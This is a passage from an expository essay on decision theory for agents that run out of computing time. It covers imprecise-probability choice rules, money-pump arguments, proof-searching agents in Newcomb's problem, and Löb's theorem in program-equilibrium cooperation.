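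Critch and Krueger quote Russell and Wefald, who wrote in 1991 that "time-limited estimates" can't obey the standard axioms and that how to revise them was an open philosophical problem. Russell and Wefald defended their formulas as heuristics that had worked in practice. Critch and Krueger complain that later theories, including the one by Halpern and Pass, still have agents use probability for the results of unfinished computations.

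This complaint is only partly fair to Halpern and Pass. Their impossible states are extra states, and the agent's probabilities over all the states can add up correctly. The agent breaks the axioms only in giving some mathematical truths a probability below 1, which Halpern and Pass intend. But they don't explain how the agent should arrive at its probabilities or change them as it computes. The usual argument for maximising expected utility also assumes an agent that ranks equivalent options equally, so it doesn't show that an agent with these estimates should maximise them. Such an agent has to rely on the estimates' practical success, as Russell and Wefald did.

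### Estimates held in the middle of reasoning

In *Unfinished business*, the philosopher Julia Staffel (2025) asks what makes an attitude rational while reasoning is still going on. She distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people hold on the way to an answer, from terminal attitudes, which they hold once they reach it. She also distinguishes two standards of rationality, pro tem ("for the time being") and pro toto ("for the whole"). Her examples include someone judging a defendant's guilt and someone searching for a mathematical proof.

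The distinction fits the estimates for 82,717. The agent's attitude at 46% is transitional, and it is reasonable given the checks the agent has done so far. It would be unreasonable for an agent that had finished, since 181 divides the number. Similarly, a juror who is still working out what the evidence shows may be 50% confident of guilt, and so may a juror who has weighed everything and found the case evenly balanced. The first juror should keep thinking and the second has no reason to, so we can't tell from the confidence level alone what either should do next.

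At a deadline, however, an agent may have to act on a transitional attitude. Staffel's distinction between transitional attitudes and conclusions helps the agent avoid presenting one as the other, but the distinction alone doesn't make an estimate a good basis for action.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues also doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is good. Both of its conditions concern what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. Suppose an agent takes the digit of π instead of the sure 0.6 in each of its first million rounds. It loses about 0.1 each time, or 100,000 in total. This loss, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, so the agent can still satisfy the theory if it behaves well afterwards.

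Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They write that a rational agent must come to bet 50-50 on remote digits it can't predict, but need not do so "out-of-the-box". They also deny that any theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds it should offer on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent needs somewhat more computing power than its hypotheses. They prove that, except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given limit can't run within that limit.

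An agent may still have good reason to choose by midpoints if it has compared thousands of pairs of options like A and B, and the option with the higher midpoint has usually turned out better. An agent that faces an unfamiliar comparison only once has no such record, and these theories don't determine which estimate it should start with.

Finally, an agent may run out of time before it has an estimate. To say that 3.6% of numbers near 2⁴⁰ are prime, it must know or work out how common primes are. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating probabilities and utilities takes computation too. They suggest that an agent could start with a set of possible probabilities and a set of possible utilities, and narrow both as it computes. Until it has narrowed them enough, A may be better under some of the remaining combinations and B under others.

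## Can the answer be left open, and how does the agent then choose?

An agent can leave an unfinished comparison open by reporting a range for each option instead of a single estimate, and then use a separate rule to choose. In the original example, the agent would report that A is worth between 4.2 and 6.1, B between 5.0 and 5.3, and C between 3.0 and 4.0. It would then need a rule for choosing between A and B, and the best-known rules lead to different choices.

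### Sets of probabilities and utilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and others held that a rational person need not have one exact probability for every event. As Chandler explains, their models represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) built a theory of choice on sets of probability functions. He named it after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. In Bewley's theory, an agent prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability function in the set.

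Suppose an agent's probability of rain ranges from 30% to 60%. It will pay anything below 30p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and it will sell such a ticket for anything above 60p. At prices in between, it prefers neither trading nor refusing. Two such agents will bet against each other on an event only if one agent's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest. Bewley thinks this may explain why people rarely bet even though they often disagree.

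Agents can be unsure of their utilities too. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes agents who regard several utility functions as reasonable and reach no overall judgement when these conflict. Blume and colleagues allow for doubt about both probabilities and utilities. They represent an agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function. One option is at least as good as another for the agent if its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. They prove that such a set exists whenever the agent's preferences meet a consistency condition somewhat stronger than transitivity. They also list lack of time and overly demanding computation among the reasons a comparison may stay unresolved.

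Their proof also lets us describe the same agent as having one utility function but being uncertain which complete ranking its partial preferences will turn into. This description fits the comparison of A and B well, because each possible result of the remaining arithmetic gives one complete ranking of A, B and C.

### Unsettled values and uncomputed values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's view that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement. On this view, the agent regards several probability functions as permissible, and no single one of them is correct. Levi contrasts this with a "black box" view, on which exactly one function correctly describes the agent's beliefs, though the agent may not know which.

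Seidenfeld (2019) distinguishes rounded probabilities from indeterminate beliefs by the rules the agent has to follow. Someone who rounds their probabilities to five decimal places is still subject to the ordinary rules, and breaks them if the rounding makes the probabilities inconsistent. On Levi's account, an indeterminate belief comes with different decision rules.

The agent comparing A and B is in the black-box position, because each option has one exact expected utility that it hasn't finished calculating.

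A time-limited agent can use the rules that decision theorists designed for sets of probabilities, since these rules require only the bounds. But an argument for one of these rules may depend on the values being unsettled, in which case it doesn't apply to an agent that has merely run out of time.

### Five rules for overlapping ranges

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several of these rules. Interval dominance rejects an option if its highest possible value is below another option's lowest. The cautious rule, Γ-maximin, picks the option with the highest worst-case value, and the hopeful rule, Γ-maximax, picks the one with the highest best-case value. The table adds the midpoint rule and Bewley's rule of inertia, under which the agent keeps what it has unless something else is definitely better. The last column shows what happens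 if B improves by 0.05, which raises its range to 5.05–5.35.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice after B improves by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | A or B | A or B |
| Cautious | B (5.0 against 4.2) | B |
| Hopeful | A (6.1 against 5.3) | A |
| Midpoints | A or B (both 5.15) | B |
| Inertia | Whichever of A and B the agent already has | The same |

A small bonus changes the choice only under the midpoint rule, so an agent that follows that rule looks indifferent. An agent that follows the cautious rule would keep choosing B until A improved by more than 0.8, and one that follows the hopeful rule would keep choosing A until B improved by more than 0.8.

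The midpoint rule also limits the agent's possible loss, which here is at most 1.1 whether it takes A or B. When two options have unrelated ranges, the one with the higher midpoint has the smaller maximum loss.

When the ranges come from unfinished arithmetic, an agent that follows the cautious rule tends to choose whatever it happened to examine first. Suppose two options are both worth 5.2, and the agent has finished calculating one of them but knows only that the other is worth between 3 and 9. The cautious rule picks the finished option, and the hopeful rule picks the unfinished one. The same tendency partly explains why the cautious agent takes B in the original example, where it had dealt with 97% of B's probability and only 81% of A's.

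The cautious choice can also change back and forth as the agent computes. Suppose more work narrows A's range to between 5.1 and 5.8. The agent switches from B to A, because 5.1 is more than 5.0. If it then finds that B is worth exactly 5.2, it switches back to B, and if it later finds that A is worth 5.6, it returns to A. Interval dominance avoids this problem because, as Troffaes points out, learning more can only shorten its list of acceptable options. Once the agent has rejected C, it never has to reconsider it.

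### Maximality and E-admissibility

Interval dominance may keep options that the agent could safely reject. Troffaes describes two stricter tests. An option is maximal if no other option has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. It is E-admissible if its expected utility is the highest, or tied for highest, under at least one function in the set.

He illustrates them with six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%:

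| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Interval dominance | Maximal? | E-admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Keeps | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Keeps | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Keeps | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Rejects | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Keeps | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Keeps | No | No |

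Bet 4 fails every test because it is worth at most 2.30, while bet 5 is always worth 2.35. Bet 6 survives interval dominance because its range overlaps with all the others. But bet 1 is better than bet 6 by at least 0.02 whatever the probability of heads, so bet 6 is not maximal.

Bet 5 is maximal because no single bet beats it whatever the probability of heads. But bet 2 beats it whenever that probability is 40% or less, and bet 3 beats it whenever the probability is above 35%. Bet 5 is therefore not E-admissible, since at every probability at least one other bet is better, but the cautious rule still picks it.

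In 1999 Levi defended E-admissibility against maximality and the cautious rule. He held that a rational choice must maximise expected utility under at least one permissible probability function. Maximality permits choices that fail this test, and the cautious rule can require them.

Suppose now that the coin has one exact probability of landing heads, which the agent is still calculating. The agent can be certain that bet 5 is not the best bet, but it might choose bet 5 anyway to limit its possible loss. Bet 5 falls short of the best bet by at most 0.53, whereas bet 3 could fall short by 0.60 and the others by more than 1.5.

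Troffaes gives a good reply to this. If the agent picks bet 2 with a probability of 20% and bet 3 with a probability of 80%, its expected winnings are 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bet 5 pays only 2.35, so an agent that can choose at random has no use for it.

The stricter tests take more computation. With n options, interval dominance needs 2n bounds, and maximality needs n² − n, one for each ordered pair. For 20 options, that is 40 bounds compared with 380. Troffaes suggests applying interval dominance first, because any option it rejects would also fail the other tests. An agent with a deadline could use the time saved to compare the remaining options.

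### Calculations that two options share

The three tests give the same result if the unfinished parts of the calculations for A, B and C are unrelated, but their results can differ when two options share an unfinished part.

Suppose an agent can travel to a job interview by train or by bus. It has worked out that the train journey is worth 1.6 and the bus journey 1.4. It hasn't finished working out what the interview is worth, but it knows the answer lies between 2 and 8. The train is therefore worth between 3.6 and 9.6 in total, and the bus between 3.4 and 9.4. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance rejects neither. But as with B and B⁺, the unfinished part is the same for both options, so the agent knows that the train is better by exactly 0.2. A test that uses bounds on the difference therefore rejects the bus.

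This also works when the shared part differs slightly between the two options. If arriving by bus might make the interview go better by up to 0.1, the train is still better by at least 0.1.

Some theories describe agents that can't make this kind of comparison. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) contrasts two agents that are reluctant to give up what they have. Bewley's agent compares the new option with the old one under each probability function, and switches if the new one is always better. The other agent knows only a range of possible values for each option, and switches only if the new option's lowest value is above the old one's highest. If the second agent had planned to take the bus, it would refuse to switch to the train, even though the train is certain to be better.

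*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) finds that similar bounds matter when complexity makes options hard to rank. An agent with inertia compares an upper approximation of the default with a lower approximation of the alternative. The paper also discusses a way to avoid the mistake about the bus. The agent first checks whether one option is at least as good as the other in every state of the world, and uses its lower bounds only if this check doesn't rank them.

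### Keeping the current option

Under the inertia assumption, an agent that already has A or B keeps it unless it prefers the other. Bewley introduced this assumption because choices between unranked options would otherwise be arbitrary. He says that it doesn't follow from rationality, though a rational agent may satisfy it.

The rule gives no answer if the agent has none of the options yet. If the agent has C, the rule requires it to move to A or B but doesn't specify which. If somebody else decides which option counts as the current one, that person effectively chooses between A and B. Designers therefore have to choose default actions carefully. A program that always took C after a timeout would do worse than one that picked A or B at random, so the agent should abandon its default once it knows that another option is better.

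A default someone else chose can contain useful information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If well-meaning administrators have made the most common contribution the default, the employee may do well to accept it. But if everyone reasons like this, they may all copy a poor choice. An agent comparing A and B has a similar reason to follow a default if whoever set it had more time to compare them.

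Inertia can also leave an agent worse off if it fails to plan ahead. Bewley gives the example of someone who borrows money now and will repay it from an uncertain future income. She thinks the probability of a low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. She ignores the small chance that someone will offer her insurance, and borrows an amount that would be sensible without it. When the offer comes, the insurance is worth buying under some of her probabilities but not others, so she refuses it. Borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little insurance if it became available would have been better under every one of her probabilities.

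Bewley accepts that nobody can plan for everything, but he attributes this to limited imagination and says that powerful computers wouldn't help. The agent with A and B, by contrast, has already listed its options and their outcomes and lacks only the time to do the arithmetic.

### Trading for something worse

If an agent without inertia leaves a comparison open, someone may be able to exploit the agent. Let A⁻ be option A with a penalty of exactly 0.1.

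1. The agent has A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent can't tell which is better, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A⁻ in exchange for B. The agent can't tell which of these is better either, so again it may accept.
3. The agent now has A⁻, although it could have kept A, which it knows to be better by 0.1.

This is a money pump, though a weaker one than usual because nothing forces the agent to accept either offer. The trader can repeat it with increasing penalties until the penalty exceeds 1.1. Beyond that, the reduced version of A is worth less than 5.0 even at best, so the agent knows that B is better and refuses to give it up.

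Bewley's agent is safe because it refuses the first offer, but refusing can also make it miss a certain gain. Suppose the agent has B, and the trader offers to swap it for A and will later offer B⁺ for A. An agent that accepts both offers ends up with B⁺, which is better than B by 0.1. An agent with inertia refuses the first offer unless it foresees the second and evaluates the two together.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell base a general argument on missed gains of this kind. Two people share a pizza, and either can veto an offer to swap it for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy best and the other likes it least. The second person vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and the first vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, even though the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni.

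Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the pair agree in advance to accept each of these swaps with some probability. The pair can choose the probabilities so that their overall chance of getting anchovy stays the same. For example, their chance of mushroom might fall from 40% to 30% and their chance of pepperoni rise from 30% to 40%, while anchovy stays at 30%. Both people prefer the new chances. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to a more complete ranking.

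They don't claim the argument is fully rigorous, and they note that it may fail if the two people expect different offers. The argument also assumes that the agent swaps only when it prefers the new option, so it counts against inertia more than against incomplete preferences in general.

### Remembering what the agent gave up

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, defends a different policy called the Caprice rule. An agent following it may swap freely between options it can't rank, but never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. After swapping A for B, it refuses A⁻ because it remembers that it could have kept A. It can still go from B to A and then to B⁺, so it doesn't miss the certain gain.

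Sami Petersen developed a formal version of this idea in 2023. His agent starts with a plan that no other available plan beats, then takes only steps that fit such a plan. He proved that the agent never follows a sequence of choices when another available sequence would certainly have been better by its own preferences. One objection is that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. But this behaviour doesn't show that it ranks the options, because it might pick a different plan if it faced the same choice again.

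The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects policies that depend on the past. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he assumes that what an agent ought to do depends only on what it can still bring about. Suppose two agents both have B and are offered A⁻, but only one of them used to have A. The Caprice rule forbids that agent from accepting and permits the other to accept, although their possible futures are the same. If Gustafsson is right, rationality can't require this difference.

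His assumption is plausible if we judge each decision separately. It is less persuasive if we judge the agent's whole program, as Russell and Subramanian proposed, because a program that records the options it has rejected does better against the trader than one that doesn't. But neither view shows that an agent with preference gaps must lose money. At most, Gustafsson's argument shows that such an agent needs a rule that its preferences alone don't justify.

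### When the comparison finishes between trades

These arguments are mostly about agents whose values contain gaps. An agent that has only run out of time faces two further problems.

First, the Caprice rule takes memory and computation. The agent has to store every option it turns down and compare each new offer with all of them, so after 1,000 refusals a single offer may need 1,000 comparisons. Some of these may also time out. The agent recognises A⁻ as worse than A only because it knows that A⁻ is A with a penalty. If the trader describes A⁻ as a new list of outcomes in a different order, the agent may not discover the connection in time, and then the rule won't protect it.

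The other problem is that the agent may finish comparing A and B after it has made a swap. Suppose it gives up A for B, continues computing, and finds that A is worth 5.6. The trader now offers A⁻, which is worth 5.5. Under the Caprice rule, the agent must refuse, because A⁻ is worse than A. But A is no longer available, and B is worth at most 5.3, so the agent should accept. It still ends up with less than it had at first, because it swapped before it knew enough, but refusing A⁻ would make the loss larger. A time-limited agent should therefore apply the rule only while it has not finished comparing the new offer with what it already has.

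The agent could also decide which trades to accept by comparing midpoints. B has a midpoint of 5.15 and A⁻ has one of 5.05, so the agent would refuse to trade B for A⁻ even if it didn't remember A. This protects the agent as long as its estimates stay the same between offers.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that leaving probabilities open is irrational in itself. In his example, Sally is about to be offered two bets, one immediately after the other. One loses $10 if a hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The other wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5.

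Suppose Sally's probability for the hypothesis runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of the bet against the hypothesis then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on it from −$7.50 to $10. Considered separately, neither bet is definitely worth taking, so she may refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because the bet against is worth taking if the hypothesis's probability is below 60%, the bet on it is worth taking if that probability is above 40%, and at least one of these conditions always holds.

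Sally could avoid the mistake by choosing a plan for both bets. Refusing both isn't the best plan under any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. Elga objects that this would make her decision about the later bet depend on what she did about the earlier one. The later bet adds the same possible win and loss to her wealth either way, and he assumes every dollar is worth the same to her. He therefore sees no reason why refusing one bet should oblige her to take the other. This objection is close to Gustafsson's, and anyone who thinks an agent may judge its plans as a whole can resist both.

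Elga's argument gives an agent with an unfinished calculation a good reason to act on a single number. Suppose the hypothesis is that the ten-thousandth digit of π is even. An agent that estimates the probability at 50% values each bet at $2.50 and takes both. It can still report that it hasn't worked out the digit. The argument requires only that the agent use the same number for both bets, whatever that number is, unless it learns more about the digit between the bets.

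### Gambles between unranked options

Open comparisons also cause difficulties when an agent has to evaluate a gamble. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges.

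A fair coin will now decide which of the two trades she makes. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would like, so it seems she should want the gamble. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has, so it also seems she shouldn't want it. Lederman turns the second thought into a principle called Negative Dominance, on which an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

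He proves that this principle conflicts with Independence, one of the standard conditions of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we mix each with a third in the same proportion. The proof also assumes that the consumer always wants more fruit and values a gamble in one kind of fruit at its average.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to her as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
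2. By Independence, an even mixture of these two gambles is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely results: four more apples, four fewer apples, four more oranges or four fewer oranges.
3. Now add four oranges to the result in which she loses four apples, and four apples to the result in which she loses four oranges. The gamble is now better than no change.
4. In two of the four results she now gains four oranges, and in one of these she also loses four apples. Together, these two results are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples for certain. By the same reasoning, the other two are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges for certain.
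5. So an even chance of the two original trades is better than no change, although she prefers neither trade to no change.

Lederman shows that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions, but it depends on the consumer having gaps in both directions, meaning she can't rank giving up apples for oranges or giving up oranges for apples. The usual theories with sets of utilities keep Independence and imply that she should take the gamble, because it is better under every exchange rate in the set. Lederman prefers to keep Negative Dominance and proves that a theory without Independence can do so consistently.

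The conflict disappears if the consumer has a definite exchange rate that she hasn't finished working out. Suppose an orange is worth r apples to her, and she knows only that r is between 1/3 and 3. Trading two oranges for four apples is an improvement if r is below 2, and trading two apples for four oranges is an improvement if r is above 1/2. Every possible value of r meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the trades is better than what she has.

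Her actual preferences therefore satisfy Negative Dominance, and she can keep Independence as well. Negative Dominance fails only if we apply it to the preferences she has worked out so far. The gamble is worth 1 + r apples to her on average, which is positive whatever r turns out to be, so she can accept it without knowing which of the two trades would be an improvement.

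## What happens when an agent that searches for proofs reaches its time limit?

When its time runs out, an agent that searches for proofs takes the option with the best result it has proved, or a default action if it has proved nothing useful. In the earlier examples, the values of A and B didn't depend on how long the agent spent comparing them. But if a predictor or another program can read the agent's code, the time limit and the default action can affect what the options are worth, because they are part of that code.

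### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (2010) writes the whole situation as a program. This world program runs the agent's program once to determine whether the closed box is filled and again to determine which boxes the agent takes, so the prediction is always right. The agent can read the code of both programs and searches for proofs about what it will get if it takes each action.

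A 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, adapts this agent to utilities that can be any real number. (UDT is updateless decision theory, developed for problems in which the environment depends on how the agent decides.) Since no program can always tell whether two real numbers are equal, the agent looks for lower bounds that are fractions:

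1. For t steps, list proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, my utility is at least u", where u is a fraction.
2. After t steps, do the action with the highest u found.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove that it gets at least $1,000,000 if it takes only the closed box, and at least $1,000 if it takes both boxes. The proofs need only the world program's code. With enough time, the agent finds them, takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

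If the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent always gets at least the highest payoff bound it finds. Acting on that bound makes the "if" part of the proved statement true, so the "then" part must be true too. For example, suppose the agent proved "if I take both boxes, I get at least $5,000,000" and then took both boxes. It would have to get at least $5,000,000, but the world program never pays that much, so this can't happen.

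The time limit still matters because it affects what is in the closed box as well as what the agent can prove. Suppose the agent needs 300 steps to find the proof about taking both boxes and 500 to find the proof about the closed box. With a limit of 400 steps, it finds only the first proof and takes both boxes. The predictor runs the same program with the same limit, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the limit were 600 steps, the closed box would contain $1,000,000.

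### Stopping on time or waiting for the ranges to separate

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that if the best action is worth an irrational number, such as π, there is no highest fraction for the agent to find. The post's author replied that the agent needs only a fraction above the value of every other action. If the other action is worth 3, a proven lower bound of 3.1 is enough.

The reader answered that time might run out before the agent had such a bound. If it had proved only that the first action was worth at least 2.9 and the second at least 3, it would choose the second. The reader proposed that the agent prove an upper and a lower bound for each action, and act only when the ranges no longer overlap. Its choice would then always be the best one if all the utilities were different. (If the best two were equal, it might never act.)

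The author objected that this rule can go wrong in Newcomb's problem because, in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the agent quickly proves "I will not take only the closed box". It can then prove anything that begins "if I take only the closed box", including that it would get exactly $0. It can also prove that taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000. These two ranges don't overlap, so the agent stops and takes both boxes. This makes the statement it first proved true, so even a sound proof system could contain that proof.

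The agent with a time limit avoids this mistake if the limit is long enough. It uses only lower bounds, so a proof that the closed box yields at least $0 doesn't cancel a proof that it yields at least $1,000,000. An early proof of "I will not take only the closed box" would let the agent prove that taking only that box yields at least $1 billion. The agent would then take only that box, making the proved statement false, so a sound system can't produce such an early proof.

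The reader replied that the rule about ranges also works if the agent has a safeguard called the chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action it can prove it won't take. A sound system therefore can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The author had doubted that the safeguard could work with ranges, but later conceded the point. Both still saw value in the version with a time limit. The reader liked it because it needs no safeguard, although somebody has to choose the limit.

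The concession doesn't let a real agent do without limits. The safeguard comes from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). Slepnev credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent in that paper can consult an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement has a proof. A real agent can search for a proof of "I will not do a", but if it hasn't found one, it generally can't tell whether one exists. Slepnev wanted to avoid a limit on proof length because such a limit is "a magic constant" that doesn't follow from the description of the world.

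In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev makes the limit depend on the proofs the agent finds. The agent searches until it has a result for every action. If the longest proof has length L, it then looks for proofs of "I will not do a" shorter than 10ᴸ, and takes action a if it finds one. Suppose it first found a misleading proof that action 2 yields 0, when the action yields 10. The second search would normally be long enough to include the proof that action 2 yields 10. Together, the two results prove that the agent won't take action 2. The agent would find this proof and take action 2, making a proven statement false. A sound system therefore can't produce the misleading proof first.

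This method fails if the misleading proof is so short that the correct one is longer than 10ᴸ characters. It is also impractical, since after finding a proof of only 100 characters, the agent would have to search through proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search and have access to Slepnev's imaginary device. The paper proves that, for these agents, a strategy equivalent to the chicken rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

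### A comparison with no consistent verdict

More time would not help an agent with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues use to show a contradiction in logical omniscience. The agent chooses between a sure payment of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment and 0 otherwise, so the second option is worth 1 only when the agent doesn't take it.

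A logically omniscient agent that chooses the better option can't reach any of the three verdicts without making it false:

| Verdict | What the agent takes | What the second option is worth | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment is better | The sure payment | 1 | No |
| The second option is better | The second option | 0 | No |
| They are equal | Either | 1 or 0, never 1/2 | No |

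This isn't an unfinished comparison, because there is no verdict left to find. It isn't a preference gap either, because the agent wants the larger payment.

The agent can still choose sensibly by comparing what it would get from taking each option. By searching for lower bounds, it can prove that it gets 1/2 if it takes the sure payment. It would get 0 from taking the second option, so it takes the sure payment. The second option is then worth 1, but the agent could not have collected that money, because the option pays 0 if the agent takes it. Bounded inductive agents also learn to take the sure payment in nearly every round.

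If the agent instead waits for a consistent verdict, its default action determines its payoff. It always gets 1/2 if the default is the sure payment and 0 if the default is the second option.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from an example by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, with the first player's payoff given first:

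| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each can base its choice on the other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This cooperation is fragile, because changing a single character in one copy makes both defect.

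Critch and colleagues study programs that try to prove what their opponent will do. Each program checks every string of up to k characters to see whether it is a proof, so k works like a time limit. One program, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The other, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

If k is 10, the cooperate-by-default program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects. The proof that this opponent defects is easy, but it doesn't fit into 10 characters. The program gets 0 and its opponent gets 3. If k is a billion, the program finds a proof and defects, so both get 1.

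The defect-by-default program never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate too. The cooperate-by-default program never defects against an opponent that cooperates, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect.

The outcome is harder to predict when either program meets its own copy. The defect-by-default program cooperates only if it proves that its copy cooperates, which the copy does only if it proves that the first program cooperates, and so on. It seems that neither search can succeed, so both programs must defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members about this case, and about 95% predicted that the search would run out of time and the program would defect.

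Critch and colleagues prove that the opposite happens if k is large enough:

| Program | If both searches ran out | What happens against its copy for large k |
|---|---|---|
| Defects unless it proves cooperation | Both defect and get 1 | Both cooperate and get 2 |
| Cooperates unless it proves defection | Both cooperate and get 2 | Both defect and get 1 |

### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that",

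□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement that the defect-by-default program cooperates with its copy. If P has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, we should then expect a proof of P.

The original theorem allows proofs of any length, so it doesn't show that this proof fits within the limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, introduced a version for limited searches. Critch and colleagues outline the argument roughly as follows, where a "short" proof is one well within the limit:

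1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S has a short proof, both programs cooperate". A standard result in logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a short proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs search for such a proof and cooperate if they find one. So if S has a short proof, both cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so we have now proved S.
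4. The proof of S is itself short if k is large enough. By S, both programs therefore cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit k because its length grows much more slowly than k. One proof covers every k above some threshold, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down. A trillion takes only 13 digits to write, but a program with that limit can search proofs a trillion characters long. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof that checks another proof is at most a fixed number of times as long as the one it checks. They don't calculate how large k must be.

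If we replace "cooperate" with "defect" throughout, the same argument shows that two programs that cooperate by default will both defect. Each searches for a proof of defection and defects if it finds one, so the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling. No similar argument shows that they cooperate, because they don't act on proofs of cooperation.

The result also holds when a program can't be certain that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9 and k is large, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

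Searching every string would take far too long in practice. With the 100 characters that Critch and colleagues' program uses, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters. But the argument doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. A practical version would need a good way of guessing which proofs to try first.

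### When more time leads to a worse choice

Löb's theorem can also lead a single agent to make a worse choice after a longer search. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 yields one amount and taking $10 yields a smaller amount. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

With a long enough search, the agent proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0" and takes the $5, even though $10 is more. If this statement has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent can therefore prove from its own code that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself.

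An agent with a short time limit would have taken the $10 by default, which was the right choice. More computation led to the wrong one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the result depends on which action is the default and which one follows from a proof.

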